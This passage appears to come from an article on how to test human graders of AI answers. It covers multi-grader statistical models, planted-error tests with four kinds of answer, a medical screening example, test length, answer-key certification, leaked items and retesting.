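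A third method uses several graders' verdicts on the same answers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979 to estimate clinicians' error rates when nobody knows a patient's true condition. In a simple version for grading, a computer first treats the majority verdict on each answer as correct and estimates each grader's false acceptance and false rejection rates from it. It then estimates how likely each answer is to be right, giving more weight to graders who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

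The usual form of the Dawid-Skene model assumes that graders' mistakes are independent once we know whether an answer is right. This assumption fails for the two source readers from the hundred answers, who would always outvote a single expert. The first round would therefore estimate that the readers make no mistakes and the expert makes many. The second round would then give the readers even more weight, and the estimates would settle on the wrong result.

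None of the three methods detects an error that the graders share. The two source readers could also pass hidden repeats by finding the same sentence in the source each time, and could score well on the Weiss-Shanteau index by consistently marking answers on how closely they follow the source.

A newer test, proposed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), checks whether an AI system can replace human annotators. It compares the system with at least three people on 50 to 100 examples to see whether its labels match the group's at least as well as another person's would. At least one AI model passed on nine of ten datasets. A panel could assess a human candidate in the same way, but the method has a similar weakness, because a candidate who avoids a mistake that the existing members share will look worse.

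A few known answers can help correct these methods. In the Dawid-Skene model, the panel can hold the verdicts on its test answers fixed while the computer estimates the rest. The source readers' false acceptances on the test answers will then count as mistakes. But with a few dozen test answers among thousands of others, the readers' agreement on the rest may still dominate the estimates, so the panel should also report each grader's results on the test answers alone.

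### Four kinds of answer

To tell subject experts from graders who have only read the source, a test needs right answers that don't sound like the source and wrong answers that do. Royer, Hastings and Hook (1979) built something close to this in *A Sentence Verification Technique for Measuring Reading Comprehension*. Schoolchildren read twelve-sentence passages, then judged without looking back whether test sentences meant the same as something in the passage.

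The results below are for 21 fifth-graders and 33 sixth-graders reading texts at their own level. Guessing would get 50%.

| Test sentence | Fifth grade, correct | Sixth grade, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the passage | 89% | 86% |
| Same meaning in different words | 54% | 62% |
| One word changed so that the meaning differs | 73% | 52% |
| On the same theme but not in the passage | 90% | 86% |

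The children did well when the wording pointed to the right answer and much worse when it misled them. Royer and colleagues suggest that the pattern of errors can show how someone reads. A person who reads word by word should struggle with the two middle rows. A person who relies on general knowledge instead of reading carefully should recognise paraphrases but miss changed words. This second reader is much like a subject expert who grades from memory without opening the source.

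This test measures whether a sentence fits the passage, not whether it is true, and Royer and colleagues designed it so that readers wouldn't need to make inferences. Knowing the subject does not always raise scores. Greene (1990), in *The effects of computer-administered instructions*, tested 157 university students from psychology classes, and those who read about an unfamiliar subject did better than those who read about a familiar one. The unfamiliar passages may just have been easier, but a panel shouldn't assume that a sentence test will identify its experts.

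A version for graders should therefore have them judge whether an AI answer is correct, and include errors that take reasoning to find. The example below uses medical statistics, with invented scores to show what a panel might expect.

The graders have a guide to a screening test. It gives the test's sensitivity as 90%, meaning that 90% of people with the disease test positive, and its specificity as 95%, meaning that 95% of people without the disease test negative. The AI answers are about a population in which 1% of people have the disease. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 also test positive. So 90 of the 585 people who test positive, or about 15%, are ill.

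The full test has 80 AI answers on different topics in medical statistics, 20 of each kind. The table gives one example of each kind and shows how many verdicts each grader gets right.

| Kind of answer | Example | Source reader (of 20) | Subject expert (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, close to the source | "90% of people with the disease will test positive" | 18 | 19 |
| Right, unlike the source | "Only about 15% of people who test positive have the disease" | 8 | 17 |
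| Wrong, close to the source | "The sensitivity is 90%, so someone who tests positive has a 90% chance of having the disease" | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong, unlike the source | "The test will miss about a third of the people who are ill" | 18 | 19 |

On the first and last kinds, the source reader gets 36 of 40 right and the expert gets 38. A panel that used only these kinds of answers would conclude that the two graders were about equally good. On the middle two kinds, the source reader gets 12 of 40 right, which is worse than guessing, and the expert gets 33.

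Over the whole test, the source reader has a false acceptance rate of 45%, a false rejection rate of 35% and a d′ of about 0.5. The expert's figures are 12.5%, 10% and about 2.4. The panel can also compare how often each grader passes answers that sound like the source and answers that don't. Half the answers in each group are correct, so a perfect grader would pass 50% of each. The source reader passes 85% of the answers that sound like the source and 25% of the others. The expert passes 57.5% and 45%.

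Right and wrong answers should be similar in length and sound equally confident, or graders could use style as a clue. A few people should also take the test without the source, as one of Greene's control groups did. If they do well on the answers that are supposed to be easy for source readers, those answers can be judged without the source, and the panel should replace them.

### Asking graders to locate the error

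A grader who rejects an answer should have to identify the sentence that contains the error and say what is wrong with it. Otherwise, a grader who rejects everything gets a perfect score on the incorrect answers.

The explanation also shows whether the grader had a good reason. In the screening example, a source reader might reject the 90% claim because the guide never mentions the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. The verdict is correct, but the same objection would lead them to reject the correct figure of 15%. An expert would point out that the claim confuses the share of ill people who test positive with the share of people with positive results who are ill.

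The examiner could then ask how common the disease would have to be for the 90% claim to be true. The answer is one person in three. Out of 900 people, 300 would be ill, and 270 of them would test positive. So would 30 of the 600 healthy people, which means 270 of the 300 positive results would be correct. A grader who can work this out has understood the error rather than just recognised a well-known fallacy.

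Someone has to mark the explanations, which takes time but needn't add much error. In the BMJ trial, two researchers who did not know which group each reviewer belonged to independently counted the planted major errors each review mentioned. Their counts had an intraclass correlation of 0.91. If a grader finds a real mistake that the tester didn't plant, the panel should give credit for it and correct the answer key.

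### How many answers a test needs

Short tests give imprecise results. If a grader catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%. The score is 80% either way, but only the longer test shows that the grader probably catches at least two-thirds of errors like these.

The effect on hiring is easier to see with a pass mark of 70%.

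| Grader's true detection rate | Chance of passing with 20 planted errors | Chance of passing with 100 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 99% |
| 60% | 25% | about 2% |

With 20 planted errors, a quarter of the weaker graders pass, and about one in eleven of the better ones fail. The short test can still reveal large differences. In the invented screening test, the source reader scored 12 of 40 on the two difficult kinds, with a confidence interval of about 18% to 45%, and the expert scored 33 of 40, with an interval of about 68% to 91%.

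Small differences in ability are much harder to measure. The lenient and strict graders had d′ values of 1.39 and 1.68. Even if each graded 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.6, twice the difference. A panel shouldn't rank graders whose d′ values are that close.

A test with 200 answers would also take almost 17 hours at five minutes per answer, which is about the pace of the RAND research assistants. Mathematical proofs would take far longer. A panel could instead hide test answers in the graders' ordinary work. Someone who receives two wrong test answers a week will have graded about 100 of them in a year. Hidden tests also measure how carefully people grade when they don't think anyone is checking.

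The proportion of wrong answers matters too, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Strong AI systems also make few errors, so a test in which half the answers are wrong may overestimate how many errors graders catch at work. But if only 5% of the answers are wrong, a grader has to read 2,000 answers to see 100 wrong ones. It is therefore better to measure graders' ability with a test that contains many wrong answers, and their attention by hiding a few wrong answers among the ones they normally grade.

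### Who certifies the test answers

The results depend on whether the answer key is right. Where possible, the panel should choose questions that a calculation or a checked proof can settle, as in the screening example. For other questions, it needs several experts to decide the answers separately. These experts should not be among the graders being tested, and preferably they trained in different places.

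In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online checklist to judge whether papers reported nine aspects of a trial adequately. On average, they agreed with two systematic reviewers (specialists in assessing published studies) on 6.39 of the nine, compared with 5.03 for the usual peer review. The result suggests that a checklist and some training help beginners, but if the two reviewers misjudged an item, anyone who judged it correctly lost a mark.

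A planted error may turn out to be harmless, and the original answer may already contain a mistake. One expert should therefore confirm that the original is correct, and another should read the altered version without knowing what changed. The second expert may miss a subtle error, so if they don't report one, the panel can show them the change and ask whether it makes the answer wrong.

Even a few errors in the answer key can change who passes. If 4 of 40 answers marked wrong in the key are right, a perfect grader will appear to catch only 36 of the 40, or 90%. A panel with a pass mark of 95% would reject this grader. Graders should therefore be able to challenge an item, with reasons. If the certifiers agree, the panel should remove the item and rescore everyone who saw it.

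Planted errors may also be cruder than real ones, so the panel should include mistakes that AI systems made on their own and that experts later confirmed, such as the nonexistent theorem quoted in First Proof's submission 4C. Unpublished examples are better, though, because graders may already know the published ones.

### Leaks and AI help

The researchers in the BMJ trial had changed the test papers' titles and removed the authors' names, but several reviewers still discovered through literature searches that the papers were altered versions of published articles. Some assumed that the papers must therefore be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them and looked harder for errors.

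*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* used papers from 2004 to 2007 that its trainee doctors were unlikely to have read, with ten errors planted in each. Using unfamiliar papers reduces the risk that participants will remember one, but they can still look it up. A panel is safer writing new questions and getting new AI answers to them.

Leaked test items raise weak graders' scores the most. Someone who catches 60% of unfamiliar errors but already knows a quarter of the test will score about 70%. The panel should keep several versions of the test and compare results on old and new items. If graders do much better on the old ones, those items have probably leaked. The panel can use items it is about to retire to explain mistakes to graders.

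Graders who aren't allowed to use AI at work should take the test in a supervised room. Those who are allowed should take it with the same AI tools they use at work, and the test should include answers that those tools misjudge. Otherwise, a grader who copies every verdict from the AI could get a perfect score.

The panel can run current chatbots on the test beforehand to find answers they misjudge. If a grader makes the same mistakes as a chatbot and few other mistakes, the grader may have copied from it. This pattern is only a reason to look further, because people may also find those answers difficult. The panel can compare the grader's mistakes with those of people who took the test under supervision, then ask the grader to explain some verdicts in person.

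### Retesting and graders who fail

About six months after the second paper, the BMJ researchers could no longer show a clear benefit from training. Collins failed to recognise correct answers about underground detectors because his knowledge was ten years out of date. A panel might therefore retest its graders every six to twelve months, and sooner if the AI system changes, since a new system may make different mistakes.

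It is fair to let graders retake a short test they failed, but repeated attempts also give weak graders more chances to pass by luck. A grader with a true detection rate of 60% has about a 5% chance of catching at least 16 of 20 planted errors. With three attempts on different versions, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 15%. A panel can avoid this by combining the results of all attempts and scoring them as one longer test.

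The panel's next step depends on why the grader failed. A grader who rejects too many answers of every kind but still has a high d′ probably needs a clearer standard and some examples. A grader who misses plain contradictions of the source may be rushing, and the panel can check whether more time helps.

A grader who accepts wrong answers that sound like the source probably doesn't understand the subject well enough, and a one-day workshop is unlikely to change that. Schroter and colleagues note that earlier research linked better reviewing to extended training in epidemiology and statistics, though people who choose such training may already differ from those who don't. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests that longer, more structured programmes might produce lasting improvement, and proposes using test manuscripts to measure how well reviewers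 find problems. Until the grader passes a new test, the panel should have someone else judge whether such answers are correct.

If hidden tests show that a grader accepts too many wrong answers but rarely rejects right ones, most of the mistakes in their earlier grades will be among the answers they passed. A subject expert can first regrade a random sample of those answers. If 10 of 50 turn out to be wrong, the panel should regrade the rest, starting with the answers that could do the most harm.
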